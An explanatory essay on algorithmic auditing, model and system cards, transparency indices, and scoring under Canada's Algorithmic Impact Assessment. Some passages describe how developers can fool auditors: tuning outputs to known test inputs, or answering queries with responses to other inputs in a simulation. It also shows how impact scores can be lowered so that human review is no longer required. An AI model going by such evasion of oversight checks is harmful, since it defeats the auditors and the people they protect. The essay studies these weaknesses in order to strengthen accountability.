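# Algorithmic Audits, Transparency and Human Oversight, and the Limits of Audits as Accountability

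## What an algorithmic audit is and what accountability requires

An algorithmic audit is an independent assessment of a named system or practice against stated expectations, meant to hold someone accountable for the result. These systems sort job applicants, score families for the risk of child abuse, match faces, flag welfare claims and rank what people read. Organisations increasingly let such software make or shape decisions about people, who can rarely see how it works. Lawmakers and companies now use audits as one remedy, alongside published documentation, impact assessments and rules that keep a human in charge.

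Algorithmic auditing owes at least as much to social science as to accounting. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers pairs of equivalent résumés, one under the name "Emily" and the other under "Lakisha", and counted the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed using the same method on internet platforms. It opens with the case of SABRE, a flight-booking system owned by American Airlines that tended to list American's flights first. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered that reservation systems' ranking criteria be disclosed to anyone who asked.

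### The parts of an audit

The definition above follows *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 341 academic audit studies as well as work by journalists, law firms, regulators and consultancies. The target of an audit has to be a specific object, preferably one in real use, though auditors can sometimes test an open-source substitute. One audit of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio, for example, tested OpenCV, the open-source software it was built on. Studies of hypothetical models that researchers had trained themselves did not count as audits. Independence means that the auditors work separately from the engineers, even if one company pays both. The expectations, or standard, can be as loose as a set of ethical principles or as exact as a number.

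The best-known measure comes from hiring and is called the impact ratio. It is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a screening tool selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination but does not prove it. This tool would have to select 48 women to reach 0.8. The ratio is unstable in small groups. If a tool selects three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, and selecting one more woman raises it to 1.

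Besides a target, a standard and an auditor, an audit needs evidence, an audience and some prospect of a consequence. The audience may be the company's own lawyers and engineers, a regulator or the public. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, treats measuring performance as only one stage and says the audited organisation must also face consequences, or at least be responsible for acting on the findings.

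A developer that measures its own hiring tool and gets a figure of 0.75 has carried out a test or evaluation. This becomes an audit when someone outside the engineering team compares the figure with a stated expectation and reports the result to people who may act on it. An impact assessment is a structured review, usually before deployment, of whom a system may affect and how. The organisation that wants to use the system often fills it in.

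People often use these terms more loosely than these distinctions suggest. Many computer scientists also use "audit" in a narrower sense. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), for example, adopts a definition of an audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm to infer its hidden workings. That definition would exclude a review of a company's files, and it doesn't mention accountability.

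### Who does the auditing

In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff examine it. In a commissioned audit, the organisation hires someone to do this, and in an outside audit, people examine it without its consent or payment from it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field with 152 respondents, calls these first-, second- and third-party audits.

Internal auditors have the best access and are well placed to get a problem fixed. But their findings rarely become public, and outsiders seldom learn whether anyone followed the recommendations. In one exception, it became known in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

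Commissioned auditors get their access by contract, so the client usually picks them, pays them and has a say in what gets published. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of making people sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the report.

Outside auditors choose their own questions and publish what they like. The news organisation ProPublica, for instance, showed that a commercial score for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. Outside auditors lack access, however, and may face retaliation from the companies they study.

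Birhane and colleagues class hired auditors as "internal" because they have a contract with the target. Their category includes the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to hire, so readers of an audit report labelled "independent" still have to find out who paid for it.

### How auditors gather evidence

Sandvig and colleagues were sceptical of auditing an algorithm by reading its code, although this seems the most direct method. They argued that no programmer writes a line telling the software to discriminate against applicants who are not white, and that harmful behaviour may appear only when the code runs on particular data. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) partly supports their view. Bekavac and Mayer examined the roughly 615,000 lines that the social network X has published from its recommendation system,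 starting from the timeline that users see and tracing each decision back to what produced it.

Bekavac and Mayer learned things from the code that outputs alone would not have revealed. In 2023 the code multiplied the ranking scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for viewers who followed them and by two for viewers who did not. By the 2025 release those boosts had been removed or were in code that no longer runs. Checkmark status still feeds a ranking model, but X has not released the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether paying raises a post's score. The 30 weights that determine which kinds of engagement count are all set to zero in the published files, and X has not disclosed the values it uses. In total, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where running code depends on something missing from the release. An auditor in this position knows which mechanisms exist but not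 how strongly they act, and cannot confirm that the published code is the code in use.

Querying the system avoids that last difficulty, provided the auditor can reach the actual system. The auditor sends inputs, records the outputs and looks for patterns. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this "black-box" access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the weaknesses of this method. Nobody can test every input, so the findings depend on which inputs the auditor chooses. A developer who knows the test inputs can also correct the outputs for them without fixing the underlying flaw.

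How much an auditor's access matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what they could see. One task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Raising the number of queries, within a range of 4 to 100, cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the auditing network was large enough, while access to the model's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. In another task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at detecting this, regardless of the number of queries. Detection improved when the auditor could see the model's raw scores and internal layers. These were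 simulations on small classifiers with five input features, so the figures will not carry over to a commercial system. It is still plausible that auditors can measure a disparity in a model's outputs from the outputs alone but need to see inside the model to detect cheating.

Where a system adapts to each user, auditors can use scripts to create matched fake users, or "sock puppets". As in a résumé experiment, the accounts differ in one respect, such as stated gender or viewing history, and the researchers compare what each account receives. According to *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), researchers favour this method because it gives them the most control over the variables and avoids the cost of recruiting people. However, how well the results apply to real users depends on how realistic the fake ones are. Sandvig and colleagues wrote in 2014 that fake accounts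 also feed false data into the system, break platforms' terms of service and, on their reading of US computer-crime law at the time, might well be illegal.

Collecting data from real users deals with the realism problem. Volunteers or paid participants run assigned searches or share what the platform showed them. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of 62 audits, found 16 that used crowdsourcing and credited the method with providing real-world data that can even support some causal conclusions. But the sample has to include enough people whom the system might disadvantage, which is expensive. People also misremember what they saw and are reluctant to share anything about their health or money. If researchers only observe, they may find that poorer users get worse results without being able to say why.

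None of these methods examines the organisation behind the software. For that, an auditor has to inspect design documents, training data, internal test results, settings and minutes, and draw on the recollections of staff. Casper and colleagues point out that such material lets auditors trace a fault to a developer's decision. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which concerns audits under the DSA, inspecting records and controls has the widest scope, since it can cover security, moderation policy and governance. However, auditors could confirm that a platform's controls were visible and working when they looked, but acknowledged that they could not assess how the system behaved over the whole period. Continuous testing of behaviour can detect a control that loses its effect as the algorithm relearns, but it does not show how the organisation's internal procedures work. Inspection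 also depends on developers keeping good records, and Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

In practice, auditors' choice of method depends more on access than on merit. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024) counted the methods used in 176 published audits of public-facing platforms. Of these, 87 collected results without imitating any particular user, 48 imitated users with specific characteristics, 32 used crowdsourcing, and one read source code. Most of what the public knows about these systems therefore comes from observing their outputs.

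### What accountability requires

A rigorous audit can still change nothing, so it matters how accountability is defined. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, is the usual starting point. It describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister, and a forum, such as a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

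In this account, transparency alone does not qualify as accountability, because an organisation can publish everything without any particular body examining it. There must also be a possibility of consequences, even if the forum never imposes them. Some scholars dispute this requirement and hold that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens replies that without it the actor is merely volunteering information. He reads "consequences" broadly, so a reward, a ruined reputation or a hard television interview can count as well as a fine.

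An audit supplies little of what is on this list. For the hiring tool with a ratio of 0.75, the auditor provides information about the vendor's conduct and a basis for judging it. The audit does not in itself oblige the vendor to explain the figure, let rejected applicants question anyone, or impose a penalty. A statute may create the obligation, and a regulator or court may do the questioning and punishing. Without these, it is left to customers and the press to hold the vendor to account. Bovens makes a similar point about government audit offices, which can expose waste and recommend improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament has to press the minister, who presses the agency. An outside auditor of a private company often has no equivalent body to turn to.

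Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies this kind of definition to AI and notes that writers on the subject focus on getting information and often leave out the debate between forum and actor. Kun also adds changing the system as a final step, arguing that accountability exists to improve future conduct.

What Bovens calls the problem of many hands further complicates accountability. With algorithms, responsibility is often split between the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it on people. For example, when a vendor writes a scoring model and an employer chooses the cut-off, each can blame the other.

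Birhane and colleagues found that the effects of academic audits were often unclear, and that only 14% of the abstracts of audits of products, models and algorithms mentioned accountability. They credit Foxglove, a British non-profit that brings legal challenges, with much more visible results, including the reversal of the algorithm that graded A-level exams and a halt to one that the Home Office used to sort visa applications. Foxglove probably achieved more because it took its complaints to bodies that could compel an answer, not because it measured better than the academics did.

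### Three questions about a passed audit

Even where a forum exists and can impose consequences, "it passed the audit" can mean that the system met the rule, that meeting the rule served the rule's purpose, or that the system is morally acceptable. A compliance audit checks only the first.

Suppose the vendor adjusts its tool until it selects 48 women for every 60 men. The ratio is now 0.8, so the tool meets the four-fifths rule. The rule is meant to catch unfair exclusion from work, but meeting it does little to prevent that exclusion if the vendor calculated the ratio on another employer's applicants, or if interviewers then reject most of the women the tool selected. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* examines this kind of gap, where audits can arguably comply with a standard without achieving what its creators wanted. The result may be audit washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make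 a system look more trustworthy than the evidence supports.

A moral audit separately examines whether the system is morally acceptable, meaning whether its purpose, design and effects can be justified to the people it affects. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 in a large pool, but someone who had spent years qualifying for the job could still reasonably object to it. Sandvig and colleagues argued in 2014 that an algorithm may deserve public scrutiny even when it breaks no law and its designers meant no harm. Conversely, a ratio of 0.75 might come from a job requirement that most of the rejected applicants would accept as fair.

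## Model cards: what developers write about their own systems

Auditors rely heavily on developers' documentation to learn how a system works. In the late 2010s, machine learning had no standard form for this documentation, so an organisation choosing a model often could not tell what it was designed for or whom it served badly. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document alongside a trained model. Most of the group worked at Google. They presented the paper in January 2019, which is why people usually call it the 2019 proposal.

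"Model Cards for Model Reporting" mainly calls for developers to report performance separately for different groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues point to car safety, where engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

A card has nine sections. The table fills them in for an imagined bank that uses a model to help decide who gets a personal loan.

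| Section | What the developer states | Entry for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, which version, what type, where to send questions | Version 2, by the bank's credit team, March 2026. Scores each applicant from 0 to 1 for likelihood of repaying |
| Intended use | Purposes, users and out-of-scope uses | Helps loan officers decide on personal loans of up to $10,000. Not for mortgages or for setting interest rates |
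| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Age, sex and length of credit history. The tests cover only age and sex |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, cut-offs, uncertainty | Share of reliable borrowers whom the model would reject, at a cut-off of 0.7 |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested the model on, and why | 4,000 past borrowers who repaid: 1,000 for each combination of sex and age group |
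| Training data | The same for the data the model learned from, as far as possible | 60,000 loans that the bank made from 2018 to 2023 |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | 12% wrongly rejected overall, but 18% of women under 30 |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken | A wrongful refusal may drive someone to a costlier lender. An officer reviews every refusal |
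| Caveats and recommendations | Known gaps and further tests needed | The data leave out everyone whom the bank refused |

The results for combinations of groups can differ sharply from those for each group alone. Suppose the loan model wrongly rejects 12% of men, 12% of women, 12% of people under 30 and 12% of people aged 30 or over. It could still wrongly reject 18% of younger women and older men but only 6% of younger men and older women. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women and many Black people could not be discriminating against Black women. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people it hired were men who worked in its factories.

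The choice of metric also matters, because the bank may worry most about lending to people who default, while applicants care about wrongful refusals. A full card would give both error rates and explain which one the bank prioritized.

Mitchell and colleagues also wrote cards for two real models. The card for a smile detector showed that its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. They also warned against using the model to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the photos had judged only how faces looked. The second card was for a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. The tool's first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth version did much better, so a card for the first version would soon have misled readers about the product.

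The proposal lets developers keep their training techniques secret and give only basic details of confidential training data. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writer, and thought standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon. They therefore recommended outside audits as well.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), a companion proposal to model cards, suggested that every dataset come with a datasheet like those for electronic components, which give operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The form has more than fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), ranging from why someone created the dataset to who maintains it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes extra questions for data about people, such as whether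 the collectors got the information from the individuals themselves or from third parties. A datasheet for the bank's loan records would have to state that they cover only people whose applications succeeded. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so a model trained on these records could repeat the bank's old mistakes without any test revealing it.

### How an internal audit uses the documents

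Auditors can use a model card as evidence, though the card is not itself an audit. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a five-stage audit in which a company's own auditors could use cards and datasheets before a product launches. Several of the researchers had also worked on the card or datasheet proposals. Their example is an imaginary consultancy with one client that wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and another that wants a tool for screening cases of possible child abuse.

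1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for and which of the company's declared principles apply. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, and hardly touch the system itself.
2. **Mapping.** They record who built which part, interview the engineers and start a list of ways in which the product could fail, a technique borrowed from aerospace. The smile detector may exclude autistic people or people from cultures where smiling for a photo is unusual. With the child-abuse tool, a false alarm may break up a family and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead.
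3. **Collecting artefacts.** The auditors check that all the expected documents exist, including the model card and the datasheet. For the photo booth, the card shows that someone might mistake a smile for happiness, and the datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the data belong to people aged 45 or younger.
4. **Testing.** They try to provoke the failures on their list, starting with the most serious. The smile detector turns out to work less well for some underrepresented groups. They then rank each risk by how likely and how severe it is.
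5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and agree a plan with the engineers. The booth can go ahead if the team retrains the model on more varied faces and leaves the smile trigger off unless customers choose it. The company may have to halt or cancel the child-abuse tool.

At the end, the auditors put everything in a single file, which an outsider could later use to reconstruct who decided what. That would partly solve the problem of many hands. But it works only if the documents exist, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that they are often scattered or missing. In that case the auditors can require the product team to write the documents afterwards, or write them themselves. Such a record is probably weaker evidence of what the engineers knew than one written when they made their choices.

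Both cases are invented, so they show how the procedure would run but not whether a real company would cancel a profitable product because of it. Raji and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. The auditors work for the same company as the people they audit, and could end up managing its reputation. The method also doesn't specify how close to equal the results for different groups must be. In addition, the audit judges the product against the company's own principles, so a product can pass without being acceptable to the people it affects.

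### What developers wrote in practice

Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, encourages developers to attach a card to each model. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the site as of 1 October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 of them, or 43%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, but the average card had only 191 words.

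| Section filled in | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues detected sections by searching for keywords, so the percentages measure only whether a section existed, and many sections had little detail. Of the sections on uses, 8.1% mentioned improper or out-of-scope uses. Evaluation sections tended to give one average for the whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had most wanted. Developers mostly described how they had trained the model, which helps other engineers, and left out where it fails. Software had generated 85% of the few sections on environmental impact, which suggests that developers disclose more when it takes no effort.

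A later study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), examined a smaller sample of 100 cards on Hugging Face and reported that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% covered out-of-scope uses, and about 20% discussed how to interpret the model's workings. These figures are higher than those of Liang and colleagues, but the samples and categories differ, so the difference does not show that cards improved. In both studies, cards gave technical details far more often than warnings.

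Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a model card affects how often people download a model. They chose 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each, spending about 40 minutes per card. They uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

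In the second batch (16 models), downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. In the first batch (26 models), they rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the control group, so the cards had no visible effect. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect. This is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and the comparison with the control group should have accounted for much of its influence. With so few models, the safest conclusion is that a good card may attract users. The experiment did not test whether these users chose a more suitable model or avoided a harmful use.

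### Whether disclosure rose or fell

Each year, the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the largest developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The indicators range from the sources of training data to the protection of whistleblowers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of all three editions.

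| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The first two editions used the same indicators, and disclosure rose between them. Much of the increase came from a change in procedure. In 2023 the researchers gathered what was already public, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Evidently the companies could have published this information earlier, and they did so once researchers who planned to publish a ranking asked for it.

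The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team changed the indicators that year and made several stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), and xAI and Midjourney (14 each). Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

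Some of the remaining decline was probably real. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, improved substantially. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, which makes it difficult for other companies to argue that such disclosure is impossible.

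Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero in 2025 on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Mitchell and colleagues had put this kind of information in the first section of the model card. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to make developers more transparent on many of the most opaque topics, which is one argument for the laws that now require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

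### From model cards to system cards

The leading laboratories now often publish system cards, which cover a model together with the safeguards around it. These are much longer than the original model cards. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, collected 22 model and system cards for recent models, totaling roughly 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, about fifty times as long as the detailed cards that Liang and colleagues wrote for their experiment.

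Readers may also need more than one card to understand a model's safety measures. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the safety measures as largely the same as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards, so a reader has to consult all three. Several of the 2026 entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page are also updates or addenda to earlier cards.

Some models had no card at launch. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its latest model, without a safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Shortly afterwards OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, its spokesperson said, "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (quoted in *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful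 Models Come With Trust Issues*). Requiring cards only for frontier models may be reasonable, but it leaves the developer to decide which of its products need one.

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Two months later xAI published the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which gives results for a related model on whether it would carry out malicious tasks and whether attackers could take control of it. Campsie and colleagues nevertheless describe a 2026 model, Grok 4.6, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

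A less obvious gap appears when a company sells several versions of a model but doesn't publish a card for each. A 2026 forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, pointed out that OpenAI had published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but not for the more capable GPT-5.4 Pro. A correction to the post adds that Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra software and computing power, and that earlier Pro versions also lacked cards. The post still argues that Pro needs its own tests because the extra computing power makes it meaningfully more capable in areas relevant to catastrophic risk. If that is right, the card for Thinking understates what customers can do with Pro.

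Chinese developers usually release models without publishing safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies ran other tests privately.

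### Whether the documents help overseers

Mitchell and colleagues expected cards to help policymakers, buyers and the people a model affects, but left the question of how these readers interpret them to later research. The download experiment does not show how they do. The limited evidence comes mainly from people who have tried to use the cards to judge a system.

Campsie and colleagues found the cards hard to compare. Laboratories test different things, and even when two report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Wan and colleagues found that companies generally publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a regulator can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or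 answers the model had already seen.

An expert reader can still learn a good deal from a system card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* presents a critical report on one of the long cards from 2026. According to the report, Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, and the card overstated how far others could verify its contents and understated how serious some declines in safety were. The report also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. These findings give some support to system cards, since the reviewers could criticize Anthropic's account only because Anthropic had published it. But the reviewers were specialists, and most readers of a card will not have the time or training to do the same.

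The people a model affects are even less likely to benefit from its card as intended. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. If the imagined bank refuses a 25-year-old woman, she could learn from its card that the model wrongly rejects 18% of reliable borrowers like her, but not whether it wrongly rejected her. The card also doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider her application.

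The clearest example of a model card working as intended concerns a narrow tool, a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. OpenAI released the classifier and its card in November 2026. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that, according to the card, the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. If the test images resemble those in circulation, the signal would miss about 387 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged as showing Black people, and between 97 and 155 of every 1,000 for the other groups.

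An organisation that uses the classifier can act on these figures, for example by lowering the threshold at which it flags an image or sending more images to human reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues, who include Margaret Mitchell, who was lead author on the original proposal, praise OpenAI for publishing them. They think other developers stay silent partly because they fear criticism or legal liability. OpenAI has exposed itself to complaints that its competitors avoid, although their tools may be no better. Rodriguez and colleagues say that OpenAI should be expected to investigate the gap and demonstrate improvement, but publishing the card does not oblige it to do either. Because the other makers publish no cards, a platform cannot tell whether switching from OpenAI's classifier to another would protect more children.

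## Canada's impact assessment for automated government decisions

Canada's federal government has tried to attach duties to disclosure, whereas publishing a model card does not usually commit a developer to anything else. A department that wants software to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers produce a score, which determines how much outside review and human control the system needs. The department assesses its own system, so this is not an audit, but experts from outside the project may have to review it.

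The requirement comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a binding policy for departments, not an Act of Parliament. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. The government amended it in June 2025, and according to *SCITUS* (2026), existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

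### Who fills in the questionnaire

The directive covers decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a visa or a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, as long as software contributed something, such as a score or a summary of the file. Hand-written rules count as well as AI if they assist or replace someone's judgement, but a program that merely applies an age limit set in regulations does not.

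The senior official in charge of the program, normally an assistant deputy minister, is responsible for the assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, recommends that a team with varied expertise answer the questions. The team should do this at the start of the design phase, to learn which safeguards it must build in, and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. The department must publish the second version on the government's open data portal in English and French, and update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

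### How the scoring works

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

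The points from the risk questions add up to the raw impact score, and those from the mitigation questions to the mitigation score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score:

- mitigation score of 61 or less: current score = raw impact score
- mitigation score of 62 or more: current score = 0.85 × raw impact score

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

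The section on data is worth slightly more points than the one on impact. A system that scored the maximum for both impact and type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. It would need another 27 points from the other sections to reach Level III.

Suppose a department plans to use software to decide who keeps a disability benefit. The raw impact score is 96, or 57%, which puts the system at Level III. The mitigation score is 61, one point short of earning the 15% deduction. The team then consults one more group and gains the point. The current score falls to 0.85 × 96 = 81.6, or 48%, which is Level II. Any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 can drop from Level III to Level II in this way, and any with a raw score from 44 to 49 can drop from Level II to Level I.

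What the department saves by dropping a level depends on the directive's list of duties. The 2023 text and the draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which preceded the 2025 amendments, agree on these:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert peer review, with at least a summary published | None | Required | Required | Required, by at least two experts |
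| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Human decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person must make the final decision | A person must make the final decision |
| Approval from above the program's own head | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The extra point therefore means that nobody has to make the final decision about each person's disability benefit, because Level II does not require it. This removes a check on the software's mistakes, although people with the final say do not always correct them. A drop from Level II to Level I removes the peer review.

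The deduction is reasonable in that it gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards early. But the safeguards that qualify a department for it may have little to do with the ones the department no longer has to provide. Good privacy protection and a clear audit trail could help a department reach 62 points, but neither replaces a person who looks at the case. The cut-off is also abrupt, because a department with 61 mitigation points gets no more credit than one with none.

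A rule that is harder to defend applies when the team does not know the answer to a question: it is instructed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is suitably cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it means that a team can get a lower risk score by knowing less about its system. A system with 87 points is at Level III, but if the team does not know the answer to a question that accounts for three of those points, the system scores 84 and falls to Level II. The second assessment, before launch, should fill such gaps if someone has looked for the answers by then.

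### Two published assessments

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage work on benefit claims gives a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The tool earned no deduction for mitigation, so its current score is also 30, which is Level I. The department used an older questionnaire. One earlier version had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

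At Level I the department did not have to obtain a peer review, analyze effects on different groups or notify claimants about the software. It described as one safeguard that officers would recalculate a claim if the client inquired about the file. People who do not know that software has handled their claim have less reason to inquire. The 2024 draft would have required a notice at every level.

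The immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), uses a more consequential system to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. It began in 2018 as a pilot on online applications from China, according to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. Its rules come partly from officers and partly from data analysis. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* explains that the system automatically approves the eligibility of routine applicants. An officer then checks for any other reason to keep them out, known as an admissibility check, and makes the final decision. IRCC (2022) stated that the system never refuses an application or recommends refusal.

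The assessment, published on 21 January 2022, put the system at Level II. The directive requires a peer review at that level but not a human decision-maker, so IRCC did more than it had to by keeping an officer in charge. However, IRCC also had a temporary Level II tool for Ukrainians seeking emergency travel to Canada, which in some cases gave the final approval itself, something the directive would not have allowed at Level III.

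The peer review of the visa system was weaker than it appears from the record. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, conducted it in 2018, before the directive existed, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the directive. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) also describes a continuing check in which officers fully review a certain percentage of the applications that the system has found eligible. This check can reveal mistaken approvals, but it reveals much less about applicants whom the system wrongly passed over for fast approval. Those applicants may wait longer or face closer scrutiny than they should.

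### How many systems have an assessment

For years nobody could say what share of federal systems had gone through the impact assessment process. In 2025 a Treasury Board official told The Canadian Press that there was no "full and complete list" of the government's uses of AI (Global News, 2025). The government published its first AI register that November. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, from 42 institutions.

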